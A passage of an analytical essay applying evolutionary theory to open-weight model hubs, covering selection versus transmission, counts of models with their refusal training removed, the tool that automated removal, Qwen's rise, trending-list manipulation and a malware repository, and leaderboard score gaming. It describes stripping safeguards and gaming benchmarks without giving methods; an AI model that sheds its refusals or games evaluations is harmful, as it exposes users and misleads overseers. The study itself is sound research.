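However, uploaders also decide how to change the model they choose, and Price treated changes in a member's own properties separately from selection. The same preference can affect either decision. A developer who wants to publish under Apache 2.0 may choose a parent that already has this licence, which adds to the selection term. Another may choose a Gemma model and replace its licence, which adds to the transmission term. The easier it is to get away with replacing licences, the less reason developers have to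 avoid restrictive parents. A strong preference for permissive licences could therefore produce a large transmission term and almost no selection.

The boundary between the two terms also depends on which models a researcher counts. Suppose a developer makes ten fine-tunes of a model that refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests. The fine-tunes refuse 75 per cent on average, and the developer publishes only the one that refuses least, at 60 per cent. If the researcher counts only the published model, the whole 30-point drop from parent to child belongs to the transmission term. If the researcher counts all ten, training lowered the average refusal rate by 15 points and selection lowered it by another 15. A researcher who has only the hub's records cannot detect this selection, because the nine rejected models were never uploaded.

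### Guided variation

Researchers who study cultural evolution call it guided variation when people change what they have inherited in a direction they prefer and then pass on the changed version. Nearly all fine-tuning fits this description. Because random mutation is undirected, guided variation may seem to make a Darwinian account of model families inappropriate.

Lo and Zhao's mathematical model suggests otherwise. It follows two lineages after a change in the environment. One already has the best behaviour for the new conditions, while the other still has the behaviour that used to be best. The population's average distance from the best behaviour is

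(share of the unadapted lineage) × (that lineage's distance from the best behaviour).

Selection reduces the share, and inherited learning reduces the distance. Both can operate at once, much like the two terms of the Price equation.

In Lo and Zhao's simulations, only one individual in 10,000 was adapted at the start. Selection alone took about 145 generations to reduce the growth lost to poor adaptation to 1 per cent of its initial value. When the unadapted lineage could also learn a tenth of the remaining distance in each generation, the time fell to 22 generations. It fell to about six when that lineage also tried one random improvement per generation, which could close up to half the distance.

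Learning also weakened selection in the model. As the unadapted lineage caught up, the two lineages began to leave nearly equal numbers of offspring, so selection had less difference to act on. Similarly, if almost every uploader on a hub switched to a permissive licence, there would soon be too few restrictive models left for selection to make much difference.

Lo and Zhao's main model assumes that learning moves a lineage towards the behaviour that leaves the most offspring. Uploaders often have other aims. Someone who fine-tunes a model to sort invoices wants accurate sorting and may not care whether anyone builds on the result. Lo and Zhao also consider a lineage that learns towards a mistaken target and so settles on the wrong behaviour. A wider search for improvements only gets it there sooner. Selection gradually increases the share of a competing lineage, but this can take a very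 long time if the target is only slightly wrong.

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reaches a similar result for AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. He derives the Price equation and uses it to show that, without mutation, selection never lowers average fitness. With directed change, average fitness can fall indefinitely, for example if every program designs a successor slightly less fit than itself. Harris proves that selection will still bring fitness toward the highest reachable value, even when most changes are directed, if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants identical to itself.

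The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think directed change makes evolution among AI systems more worrying. They expect such systems to inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of depending on useful mutations, and Steels called the potential speed "deeply alarming", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. In *Evolvable AI*, the three researchers distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without such control.

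*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, quotes an argument he disagrees with, that open-weight models look more like a case of ecology than of husbandry because they are cheap to copy and modify, and because users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which ones succeed. Boudry replies that it is still breeding when many people do it, since thousands of people, often without any plan, produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds. He adds that people with different aims will pull models in different directions, which makes it less likely that one type, such as a selfish AI, will emerge everywhere.

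Both sides accept that breeding and uncontrolled evolution meet Lewontin's conditions, and both processes contribute to the covariance term of the Price equation, which represents selection. Hub data could still help test Boudry's claim about diversity. If half of all developers prefer base models that refuse often and half prefer models that rarely refuse, their choices will largely cancel out and the covariance will be close to zero. The covariance will be large if developers with unrelated aims favour the same trait, even without coordination.

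Breeding can also spread traits that no breeder wants. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that people can judge complex AI systems only by their observable behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If models with high benchmark scores were more likely to have such a failure, developers who chose base models by their scores would spread it unknowingly.

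## How traits spread: descent, repeated invention and shared tools

A trait can become common on a model hub in three ways. Models can inherit it from a parent, developers can independently introduce it into many models, or it can spread horizontally when developers of unrelated models use the same tool or training data. Selection works only through inheritance. The other two processes can make a trait common even if the models that have it have no descendants.

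Suppose three base models have 40 descendants each, and 30 of these 120 descendants have a trait that the base models lack. The table shows the pattern each route would leave if it alone had spread the trait.

| Route | Separate origins | Bearers whose parent also has the trait | Position on the tree | Dates and records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | 1 | 29 of 30 | One branch of one family | All later than one upload |
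| Independent reappearance | 30 | None | Scattered over the families | No shared starting date, tool or dataset |
| Horizontal spread | 30 | None | Scattered over the families | All later than the release of a tool or dataset that they share |

Independent reappearance and horizontal spread look the same on the tree, so a researcher needs upload dates and model cards to distinguish them. A trait can also spread by a mix of routes, as when one developer uses a shared tool to add it to a model and others then build on that model. To measure the mix, a researcher can count the origins, meaning the models that have the trait although their parents lack it. Deleted models inflate this count. If the first model with the trait is deleted and ten of its offspring remain, a researcher who attaches them to their nearest surviving ancestor will count ten origins instead of one.

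### Models with their refusals removed

Developers of the major open-weight models usually train them to refuse harmful requests, and other people then remove this training and publish the modified models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that nobody can recall open-weight models once they have spread, so this matters for safety. Several groups have counted the modified models, which makes the loss of refusal a good example of how a trait spreads.

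10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for telltale words and went through the pages of 15 known producers. A language model then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30 per cent of them as false matches. The remaining uploads from January 2024 to early March 2026 included 3,471 originals, whose makers had deliberately removed a model's refusals, 8,164 repackaged copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. That is about 2.4 copies for each original. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

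An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), found a similar total, 11,598 uncensored language models on Hugging Face as of July 2025, but used a different definition. 10a Labs counted models that had lost their refusals, while Lin and colleagues included any model without proper safeguards, even if it had never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model that its developer released without safeguards. Most of the models they counted, 8,647, are compressed copies.

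In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) used keywords to find 8,608 repositories in September 2025. The keywords included "roleplay", which people also use for models that still refuse harmful requests. Journalists have reported counts based on labels alone. The NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026) reports more than 6,000 models labelled "abliterated", up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models had one of three such labels in July 2026.

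| Source | Date of count | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | Models without safeguards, whether removed or never present, and their copies | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match keywords, including copies | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals with refusals deliberately removed | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Originals, copies and merges | 12,182 |
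| WYSU | May 2026 | Models with one label | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models with any of three labels | Over 6,500 |

The last column falls between March and May 2026 only because the definition changed, so these figures do not form a time series. A count of one label can also grow because uploaders start using it for models they would previously have labeled differently.

Labels also miss models that lost their refusals by accident, which can happen in ordinary fine-tuning. Some labelled models still refuse. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models and found that they complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests on average, compared with 19 per cent for unmodified ones. Most labels therefore reflect a real difference in behaviour, but not a complete absence of refusals.

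### Inheritance or repeated origins

Whether this trait has spread mainly by inheritance depends on what counts as an individual. If every repository counts, the copies and merges that 10a Labs found make up 72 per cent of the total, so most models with the trait inherited it. If copies are excluded, 4,018 models remain, of which 3,471 (86 per cent) are originals, so most would have acquired the trait through a new removal.

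The 86 per cent is an upper limit. Someone may have fine-tuned a model that had already lost some of its refusals and then removed the rest, and 10a Labs does not count such cases separately. A researcher could find them by checking whether each original's parent is also on the list.

Lin and colleagues' list would be less suitable for this purpose. Their software starts with a few thousand models and datasets of known status and infers the status of the rest, partly from each model's parents and training data. A model descended from uncensored models is therefore more likely to be listed, which makes the trait appear to run in families.

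Their behavioural tests avoid this problem. They gave 55 harmful prompts to groups of twelve models, each group made by a different method, and to the models' parents. Compressed copies answered 68 per cent of the prompts without refusing, and their parents answered 72 per cent. Merges answered 66 per cent, against 62 per cent for their parents. On average, both kinds of offspring kept the trait almost completely. However, averages for such small groups are not enough to estimate heritability.

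Records of tools and datasets suggest that traits spread horizontally among the originals. Lin and colleagues found 548 models whose makers had removed refusals with one particular approach. The makers of 180 of these models named the script they had used, and they named only six scripts in total. Fine-tuned models often shared training data, and one dataset was listed on the cards of 87 models. Few of these origins were strictly independent, because most makers had learned what to do from someone else's published work.

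### A jump in the number of originals

In November 2025 a new tool automated most of the process of removing refusals. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before that and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

This resembles a rise in the mutation rate. Each new original has a parent that refuses, so its change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. The jump shows that people were producing the trait more often, but not whether models with the trait leave more offspring than others.

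The jump also fits the pattern of horizontal spread. No original made with the tool appeared in October, and 132 appeared in November. One account used it on models from 72 different base families in 79 days. A family tree would show these as 72 separate origins, although one uploader chose them all. A test that treated them as 72 independent cases would greatly overstate the evidence that the trait suits many kinds of model.

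The tool accounts for only part of the increase. It produced 54 to 55 per cent of the originals in the periods for which 10a Labs gives a share, or about 185 of the 338 a month. That leaves more than 150 a month from other or unknown methods, compared with an average of 89 a month before the tool appeared. Some of the unknown cases may come from the tool, since there is no sign of how 21 per cent of all originals were made. Output may also have been rising already, in which case the rate just before the tool appeared was above that average.

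Demand was growing too. New public applications built on such models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the rise began to accelerate months before the tool existed. The growth of Hugging Face as a whole explains less of the increase in originals. Totals recorded by Osborne, Jewitt, Wei and their colleagues imply that the hub gained about 72,000 models a month between October 2023 and August 2025, and about 108,000 a month over the following half-year. That is a 50 per cent increase, while the monthly number of originals almost quadrupled.

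A researcher who counted all repositories together could mistake the jump for a rise in fitness. If each original still attracted 2.4 copies, an increase from 89 to 338 originals a month would raise the number of new repositories from about 300 to 1,150, even though people were copying each model at the same rate. 10a Labs puts the actual total slightly lower, at 879 to 1,077 uploads in the busiest months of early 2026, or at most 2.2 copies and merges per original. So there is no sign that each original was attracting more copies than before, though some copies of the newest models may not have appeared yet.

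### Copies per original as a measure of fitness

If copies count as offspring, the 2.4 copies per original could serve as an estimate of fitness. Showing selection would also require the number of copies for similar models that still refuse, which 10a Labs did not measure. If unmodified fine-tunes of the same size and age attract fewer than 2.4 copies each, modified models have an advantage. If they attract the same number, removing refusals has no effect on copying, and if they attract more, modified models have a disadvantage.

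One producer's 192 originals drew about 1,800 copies by other people, or more than nine each. The remaining 3,279 originals drew about 6,400, or just under two each. All these models had lost refusals, so that trait cannot explain why one group attracted almost five times as many copies per model. The producer's reputation or choice of base models might explain it. A comparison of modified and unmodified models would have to account for such causes, because they could produce an equally large difference.

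A fair comparison would therefore match each original with an unmodified fine-tune of the same base model, uploaded in the same month by someone with a similar following. The researcher would then count how many copies other accounts made of each in, say, the first 90 days. Uploaders who publish both kinds of model would be especially useful, because their reputation would be the same for both.

The number of copies is also a poor guide to later use and reproduction. Models from the producer with 1,800 copies were used in 109 of the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs identified. Another model family was used in 499, mainly because a popular download service offered it by default. Quantized copies are seldom used to make further models, and none were in the Granite family. Merges would be better evidence of reproduction, but there are only 547, about one for every six originals.

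### Repackagers

The people who make these models and the people who copy them are mostly different. 10a Labs identified at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 repackagers, and only 24 per cent of the producers also repackaged models. Most producers published a single original, while three repackaging accounts made 52 per cent of all the copies.

Repackagers play a similar role for models in general. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes them as a new layer between developers and users, and reports that three such organisations together accounted for more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. One of the three is also among the five largest repackagers of modified models. This trait is therefore not unusual in having many copies.

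A repackager adds to selection on refusals if it seeks out modified models, but not if it converts every popular model. 10a Labs reports that modified models make up 80 per cent of the largest account's output, 74 per cent of the second's and 6 per cent of the third's. These percentages are uncertain, because the third account's 364 copies of modified models among more than 26,000 models come to about 1.4 per cent, not 6. But modified models make up only about half a per cent of the hub, so a share close to 74 per cent means the account preferred them.

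The second account chose models by looking for related words in their names and metadata. This is selection in Price's broad sense, because the label affected which models the account copied, but it acted on the label whether or not the model had actually lost its refusals. The largest account takes requests from the public, so its choices partly reflect what users want. Repackagers' own reasons for uploading can also produce copies without any demand for the trait.

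Copies can keep a trait available after its source disappears. Hugging Face no longer hosts the second account or its 936 copies, but according to 10a Labs other copies remain in circulation. Lin and colleagues found that 3,826 of their 11,598 models (33 per cent) were also on at least one of five other platforms. In October 2026 Hugging Face took down one model advertised for cyberattacks, but a month later Stokel-Walker found another modified version of the same base model still on the uploader's account.

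Copies protect a model better when different accounts hold them. Suppose a model has one original page and three copies, and each account has an even chance of disappearing. The chance of losing all four pages is one in sixteen if four separate accounts hold them, but one in four if one account holds the original and a single repackager holds all three copies. 10a Labs concludes that action against repackagers would affect availability more than action against producers, because so few accounts make most of the copies.

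In evolutionary terms, these copies help a modified model survive more than they help it reproduce. They give people more time to build on the model, but they do not make it a more attractive parent. They also make the family tree harder to trace, since 6 per cent of the repositories that 10a Labs found had no identifiable base model, and most of these were copies.

### Qwen's rise among base models

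A model's base family, such as Qwen or Llama, is a trait that spreads almost entirely by descent. Fine-tuning can't turn a Llama model into a Qwen model, even if both are trained on the same dataset. Nearly every derivative has the same base family as its parent, so the regression slope of offspring on parents is close to 1 and there is almost no transmission bias.

Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 per cent in August 2024 and fell to 11 per cent. Qwen's February 2026 figure may be unusually high because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. Lambert and Brand describe a steadier level of 40 per cent or more from May 2025, growing slowly. They attribute an earlier spike, in June 2024, mostly to spam.

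With transmission bias almost ruled out, two causes remain. Developers may have chosen Qwen models more often than other available models, which is selection, or Alibaba may have added more models for them to choose from. Biologists would call the second cause immigration, because the new base models have no parents in the existing population. Immigration has continued since Lambert and Brand's data end. In late 2026, Qwen's Hugging Face page listed models from a new generation, Qwen4.

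A rough calculation suggests that the number of releases explains part of the rise. If 460 of the roughly 1,500 models that Lambert and Brand track were Qwen models, and developers chose among them at random, Qwen's share would be 31 per cent. To reach 69 per cent, the average Qwen model had to attract about five times as many new derivatives as the average competitor. But many competitors were old by then, and Meta had released few new models in the previous year, so Qwen's advantage over models of the same age was probably smaller.

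Qwen's range of model sizes probably helped as well. Models with fewer than ten billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data, and small models are cheaper to fine-tune. Six small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, as many as all the models from six competing organisations combined. Qwen's lead is less consistent among models of similar size. Of the ten most downloaded models with seven to nine billion parameters, Qwen and Llama each have four, and a Llama model ranks first. This ranking counts lifetime downloads rather than recent derivatives, but it suggests that comparing models of similar size could remove much of Qwen's advantage.

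Licences are a less convincing explanation. According to TMTPost's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), a Chinese news item about a Hugging Face report, more than 80 per cent of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive licences. If this is an advantage, Alibaba shares it with its Chinese competitors, none of which has nearly as many derivatives. Lambert and Brand also credit Llama 3's earlier success to a permissive licence and a range of sizes. If both families had these advantages, that alone cannot explain why one replaced the other.

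Quality presents a similar difficulty. The best Chinese open models overtook the best American ones on two public rankings in late 2024, but their lead was much smaller than in downloads and derivatives. Lambert and Brand reply that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people tend to choose whichever model is best. This is plausible, but DeepSeek V3 put China ahead on one of the rankings, and DeepSeek's models did not become the usual starting point for derivatives. They may have been too large for most developers to fine-tune. The relevant comparison is between models that a developer could run on the same hardware.

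A researcher could test these explanations together by predicting each model's number of fine-tunes in its first six months from its size, licence, benchmark scores and release date. If Qwen models still had more fine-tunes than predicted, something else about them or their developer would have to explain the difference. One candidate is habit, since a default can attract developers even when an equally good alternative exists. Zhang (2026) reports in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* that Hugging Face describes Qwen as "embedded in the default workflow" of developers.

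Whatever caused Qwen's rise, the rise also spread Qwen's other inherited traits, an effect biologists call hitchhiking. Suppose Qwen models refused 60 per cent of harmful requests and all others refused 80 per cent. As Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 to 69 per cent, the average refusal rate of their base models would fall from 79.8 to 66.2 per cent, even if no developer had considered refusals when choosing a base.

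The popularity of base families also affects counts of models with their refusals removed. Sokhansanj found that Qwen's share of such models rose from 16.6 per cent before March 2025 to 32.1 per cent afterwards. Qwen's share of all new derivatives was at least as high for most of the later period. People therefore seem to have chosen Qwen for these modifications because it was widely used, as 10a Labs also concludes, rather than because of anything particular to its refusals, such as how easy they were to remove.

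## Visibility ranking: popularity that produces more popularity

Developers can't compare three million models before choosing one to build on. Most consider the few they have heard of or can find quickly, and a hub's lists often rank models by how many people have already chosen them. A model can therefore gain descendants because it was already popular, even if it is no better than models nobody noticed.

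### How users find models

Hugging Face lists models in "trending" order by default. Visitors can also sort them by downloads or likes, and filter them by task, size, licence, software library or the program they use to run models on their own computers, such as LM Studio or Ollama. Wu and colleagues point out that models near the top are easier to discover, so people are more likely to use them as starting points. Some advice to developers strengthens this effect. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, a guide to choosing a language model, Sayed and Schuldt (2025) suggest treating downloads, likes and trending status as votes of trust, although they warn that automated requests can inflate downloads.

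Hugging Face's trending score seems to depend mainly on recent likes, though the company does not appear to have published the formula. When a user asked about it on the company's forum, in *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, the only reply was that it was "probably not publicized". In July 2025 the highest score on the hub was 479, and it belonged to Kimi-K2-Instruct, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot had just released. The model had exactly 479 likes and only 13,356 downloads. The most downloaded model had 142 million downloads and the most liked had about 12,500 likes, but both had lower trending scores.

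A model also gains downloads when software loads it by default, without anyone comparing it with its rivals. These downloads move it up the list when people sort by downloads. In September 2025, the most downloaded text-generation model in Sayed and Schuldt's table was GPT-2, from 2019, with 11.6 million downloads in 30 days. OPT-125M came second with 8.1 million, although it had only 218 likes. Anyone who sorted by downloads to find a good base model would have seen these two obsolete models first.

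### Cumulative advantage

When the chance of being chosen grows with the number of past choices, early success leads to more success. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage. Suppose two identical models, A and B, appear on the same day, and each new user picks one of them with a probability proportional to its download count plus one. The first user is equally likely to pick either. If that user picks A, the second user will pick A with a probability of two thirds. If the second user also picks A, the probability for the third is three quarters.

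After 1,000 downloads, A will have two thirds of the total on average. It will be ahead of B in about three cases out of four and have more than 900 downloads in nearly one in five. If users had ignored the counts, A would almost always have finished with between 450 and 550.

The shares change less and less as downloads accumulate, because one more download is a much smaller proportional increase for a model with 600 than for a model with one. A researcher who began watching late might see A steadily attract twice as many users as B and conclude that users preferred something about A.

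The effect is weaker if users pay less attention to past downloads. If the chance of choosing each model were proportional to its downloads plus 100, the first download would raise A's chance only from 50 to 50.2 per cent. A would then usually get about 425 to 580 of the 1,000 downloads.

### Parallel worlds in the Music Lab experiment

Records of a real market cannot show how much of a product's success was luck, because the market has only one history. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created a market with several histories. They recruited 14,341 people, most of them from a website popular with teenagers and young adults, to a site called Music Lab that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Visitors could listen to, rate and download any of the songs for free.

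Two experiments each had about 7,000 visitors. A random fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were assigned at random to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world. Because the assignment was random, large differences between worlds had to come from the visitors' influence on one another.

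In the first experiment the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each visitor. In the second they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded songs at the top for visitors who saw download counts. The results in the table come from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a later analysis of the same data. The Gini coefficient measures inequality between songs, and is 0 if all songs have equal shares of the downloads and close to 1 if one song has nearly all of them. The last column shows how much a song's share differed, on average, between two worlds or between two random halves of the group that saw no counts.

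| Layout | Download counts | Gini coefficient | Average difference in a song's share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | Hidden | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Grid in random order | Visible | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Column in random order | Hidden | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Column in order of downloads | Visible | 0.51 | 1.3 |

Visible counts made success more unequal and less predictable, and the ordered column had the larger effect. A difference of 1.3 percentage points between worlds is large, because the average song had only 2.1 per cent of the downloads. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the group without counts. The best songs rarely did badly in the worlds with counts and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

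Krumme and colleagues divided each choice into two steps. A visitor first picks a song to try, and song i has the probability

P(i) = V_i (αA_i + D_i) / Σ V_j (αA_j + D_j),

where V is the prominence of the song's position on the screen, A the appeal of its title and D its downloads so far. The constant α plays the same part as the 1 or the 100 in the example of two models. After listening, the visitor downloads the song with a fixed probability that depends only on its quality. The best fit had an α of 900 for the grid and 200 for the column, so past downloads outweighed the titles' appeal much sooner in the column.

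With these values, simulated markets had average Gini coefficients of 0.40 and 0.52, close to the real markets' 0.35 and 0.51. Krumme and colleagues conclude that other people's choices influenced which songs visitors tried but had no direct effect on which they kept. The evidence for this is indirect because they chose α to make the simulations match the real markets.

### From songs to models

The trending list works much like the ordered column, because it gives the best positions to models that other people have recently chosen. Developers on a hub may also choose in two steps, first picking a model to test because it is at the top of a list, then deciding after the test whether to build on it. If testing works as listening did in Krumme and colleagues' account, visibility affects which models developers test, and quality affects which of those they fine-tune.

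All the songs began with no downloads and no reputation, whereas a model from a famous company has publicity on its first day. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it. Models are also released at different times, and a list based on recent likes gives new models a chance to rank highly that a list based on lifetime totals would not.

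Developers may also be harder to influence than people choosing free songs, because a bad choice of software wastes their time. Shen and Sood (2026) tested this in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* with packages of Python code. They randomly picked 100 of 622 new packages with pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They asked acquaintances to give all 100 a star, GitHub's equivalent of a like, and bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of them. Compared with the control group, the median package gained 19 stars from acquaintances alone and 69 when it also received bought stars.

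The extra stars had no detectable effect on downloads over the next five months, or on forks, the copies developers make to alter a program. Forks are the nearest equivalent of derivatives on a model hub. In a second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times, and later downloads did not rise in that case either.

*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment with a different result, in which a single fake upvote on a comment on a discussion site made later readers more likely to upvote it too. But Shen and Sood note that this effect did not appear for posts about information technology. They suggest that technically skilled people judge quality more directly, and that many developers distrust stars because anyone can buy them.

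Shen and Sood added too few stars to put any package on GitHub's trending page, so their experiment tested whether developers respond to a higher star count, not a better position. They also could not rule out that a larger or longer campaign would work. In Music Lab, too, visible counts had a much smaller effect when they did not determine the order of the songs. If the same is true of hubs, a model gains more from appearing at the top of a list than from the number beside its name. None of these experiments changed a model's position on a hub, so the size of that effect remains unknown.

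Even if position matters a great deal, a better model may eventually overtake one that had a lucky start. *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how this could happen. Some people ignore popularity and choose the best option, and its growing popularity persuades others to choose it. In Krumme and colleagues' simulations of the ordered column, visitors downloaded 39 songs for every 100 they tried in a market of normal length and 51 in one forty times longer, so they were finding better songs. But inequality also increased, with the average Gini coefficient rising from 0.52 to 0.69.

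Such a correction may be too slow for models. Suppose users try two models in proportion to their existing downloads, and 50 per cent of those who try the better model download it, compared with 40 per cent for the worse one. If the worse model starts with ten downloads and the better one with one, then, ignoring chance, the better model catches up only when both have 100,000. People engage with an open model for about six weeks on average, so most models would lose their users long before that.

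### What popular models have in common

If popularity depended only on luck and position, a model's features would not help predict it. Wu and colleagues compared the most popular tenth of their 66,909 models with the least popular four fifths on 31 features of the models' pages and files, measuring popularity separately by downloads and by likes. When they used downloads, the median model card had 451 words among popular models and 234 among unpopular ones. Popular models also had more links to code and research papers. Only 13 of the 31 features showed more than a negligible difference for downloads, and only eight did for likes.

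Small differences can add up. A program that combined 26 of the features, including the size of the model and the number of files in its main folder, scored a popular model above an unpopular one 86 per cent of the time when popularity was measured by downloads, and 85 per cent when it was measured by likes. This makes it implausible that popularity is pure luck, but it does not show that any of these features attracts users, and Wu and colleagues say that their analysis cannot establish causes.

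Wu and colleagues collected the cards and the counts at the same time, in February 2026, so some developers may have written longer cards after their models became popular. A link to a research paper may also indicate that a model comes from a well-known laboratory, whose name attracts users whatever the card contains. The study recorded the type of uploader, such as a company or a university, but not how well known it was. When the program learned from one type of uploader and then judged models from another, its average accuracy for downloads fell from about 85 to 68 per cent. Some features may therefore indicate who published a model rather than give users a reason to choose it.

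Popular models were more likely to have a configuration file, but this association may result from how Hugging Face counts downloads. It counts many of them by counting requests for that file, so a model without one could have fewer recorded downloads even if just as many people used it.

Another problem is that Wu and colleagues selected models by the outcome they were studying, which can create or hide associations. They kept only models with at least two likes, which removed 93 per cent of the models left at that step, and then studied what distinguishes models with many likes from models with few. Suppose half of all models have good documentation, half have famous makers, the two are unrelated, and a model with either one earns at least two likes while a model with neither does not. After filtering, all the poorly documented models have famous makers, but only half of the well-documented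 ones do. If fame alone determines popularity among the remaining models, good documentation will appear to reduce it.

The excluded models are especially important for studying cumulative advantage because they probably include many that resembled successful models but attracted no early attention. Comparing these with the successful models could show how much luck contributed, but Wu and colleagues' sample leaves most of them out.

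### A fake model at the top of the list

In May 2026, a repository containing malware reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list. The repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model released in April that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). The security company HiddenLayer (2026) reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* that the uploader copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word. The main change was an instruction to run a file that, on Windows computers, secretly installed a program for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency.

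The repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 504 had names consisting of a first name, a surname and three digits, 153 had an adjective, a noun and four digits, and only ten fit neither pattern. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

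Downloads are easy to inflate because Hugging Face counts requests for files. According to a post in the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, a request for information about a file counts even if the file itself is not transferred. The 244,000 downloads in 18 hours amount to fewer than four requests a second, which a single program could send. The 667 likes needed more accounts, but 479 had been enough for the highest trending score in July 2025.

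The counters show that recorded popularity can rise very quickly without real adoption. However, HiddenLayer does not estimate how many of the downloads came from people, and some visitors may well have found the repository through the trending list and downloaded it in good faith.

### Measurement error and the selective environment

False downloads are a measurement error. They change the record of a model's success without changing how many people use it or build on it. If w is a model's true number of downloads, e the number of false ones and z a trait, then

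Cov(w + e, z) = Cov(w, z) + Cov(e, z).

The last term can look like selection if the inflated models share a trait. The fake Privacy Filter, for example, had a long model card copied from OpenAI. If many malware uploaders copied long cards and inflated their download counts, long cards would seem to increase a model's popularity more than they do.

Better data can remove this kind of error. Hugging Face may already revise its figures, since users in the forum thread reported that all-time download totals fell from one day to the next, and an accurate all-time total cannot fall. Researchers can also count derivatives from distinct, credible uploaders instead of downloads.

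A ranking can change how many descendants a model actually has. If developers find a model through the trending list and fine-tune it, their fine-tunes are real descendants, even if the model reached the list through fake likes. A researcher who removed them as errors would undercount the model's offspring. The ranking is part of the model's selective environment, as the seed supply was for the finches on Daphne Major.

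| | Recorded success | True number of offspring | Expected share of a trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified counter that no ranking uses | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| Ranking that promotes models regardless of their traits | Changes | Changes | Stays the same |
| Ranking that promotes models with a trait | Changes | Changes | Rises, if offspring inherit the trait |

When a ranking promotes models regardless of their traits, as in the example of two identical models, it produces drift. Suppose 50 of 100 models have a permissive licence, and derivatives keep their parent's licence. Each model leaves one derivative, but one model reaches the top of the trending list by luck and leaves 100 more. If that model has a permissive licence, 75 per cent of the derivatives will have one too, and otherwise only 25 per cent will. The average over many repetitions would be 50 per cent,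 but a hub has only one history, and either outcome would make the Price equation's covariance between licence and number of derivatives far from zero.

Researchers can calculate how large such accidental changes are likely to be. If N models leave offspring for reasons unrelated to a trait, and the offspring inherit it exactly, the standard deviation of the change in the trait's share is

√(p(1 − p) I / (N − 1)),

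where p is the share among parents and I is the opportunity for selection. In the example I is 24.75, which gives 25 percentage points. For the 4,121 base models that Bhandari and colleagues counted, I is at least 50, so a trait that half of them have would typically move by at least 5.5 points in one generation through luck alone. By making offspring numbers more unequal, cumulative advantage increases I, and with it the change that a researcher should expect without any selection.

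A ranking can also favour a trait, which results in selection. In Wu and colleagues' data, 15 per cent of the models that were popular by likes were quantized, compared with 31 per cent of the unpopular ones. A list ordered by likes would therefore tend to place full-precision models above quantized copies, even where people download the copies more. If developers chose what to build on from the top of that list, full-precision models would leave more descendants because of their format. The trending list also favours new models, but this preference cannot make newness spread across generations, because derivatives do not inherit it.

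## Leaderboard gaming and uploader incentives

Leaderboards rank models by test results instead of popularity, so they should help developers find good models to build on. But a public ranking also gives uploaders a reason to raise their scores by any means available. If developers then build on the top models, the new models inherit whatever produced the scores, which may include the effects of training on the test questions.

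### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face launched the Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. Its article *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that developers' published scores were hard to compare because they often came from settings that favored the developer's own model. The leaderboard ran the same tests on every model. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) lists the six tests in the first version: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), MMLU (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) and GSM8K (mathematical word problems). The leaderboard ranked models by their average score on the six tests. By mid-2024 it had evaluated more than 7,500 models and had over two million visitors, according to Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*.

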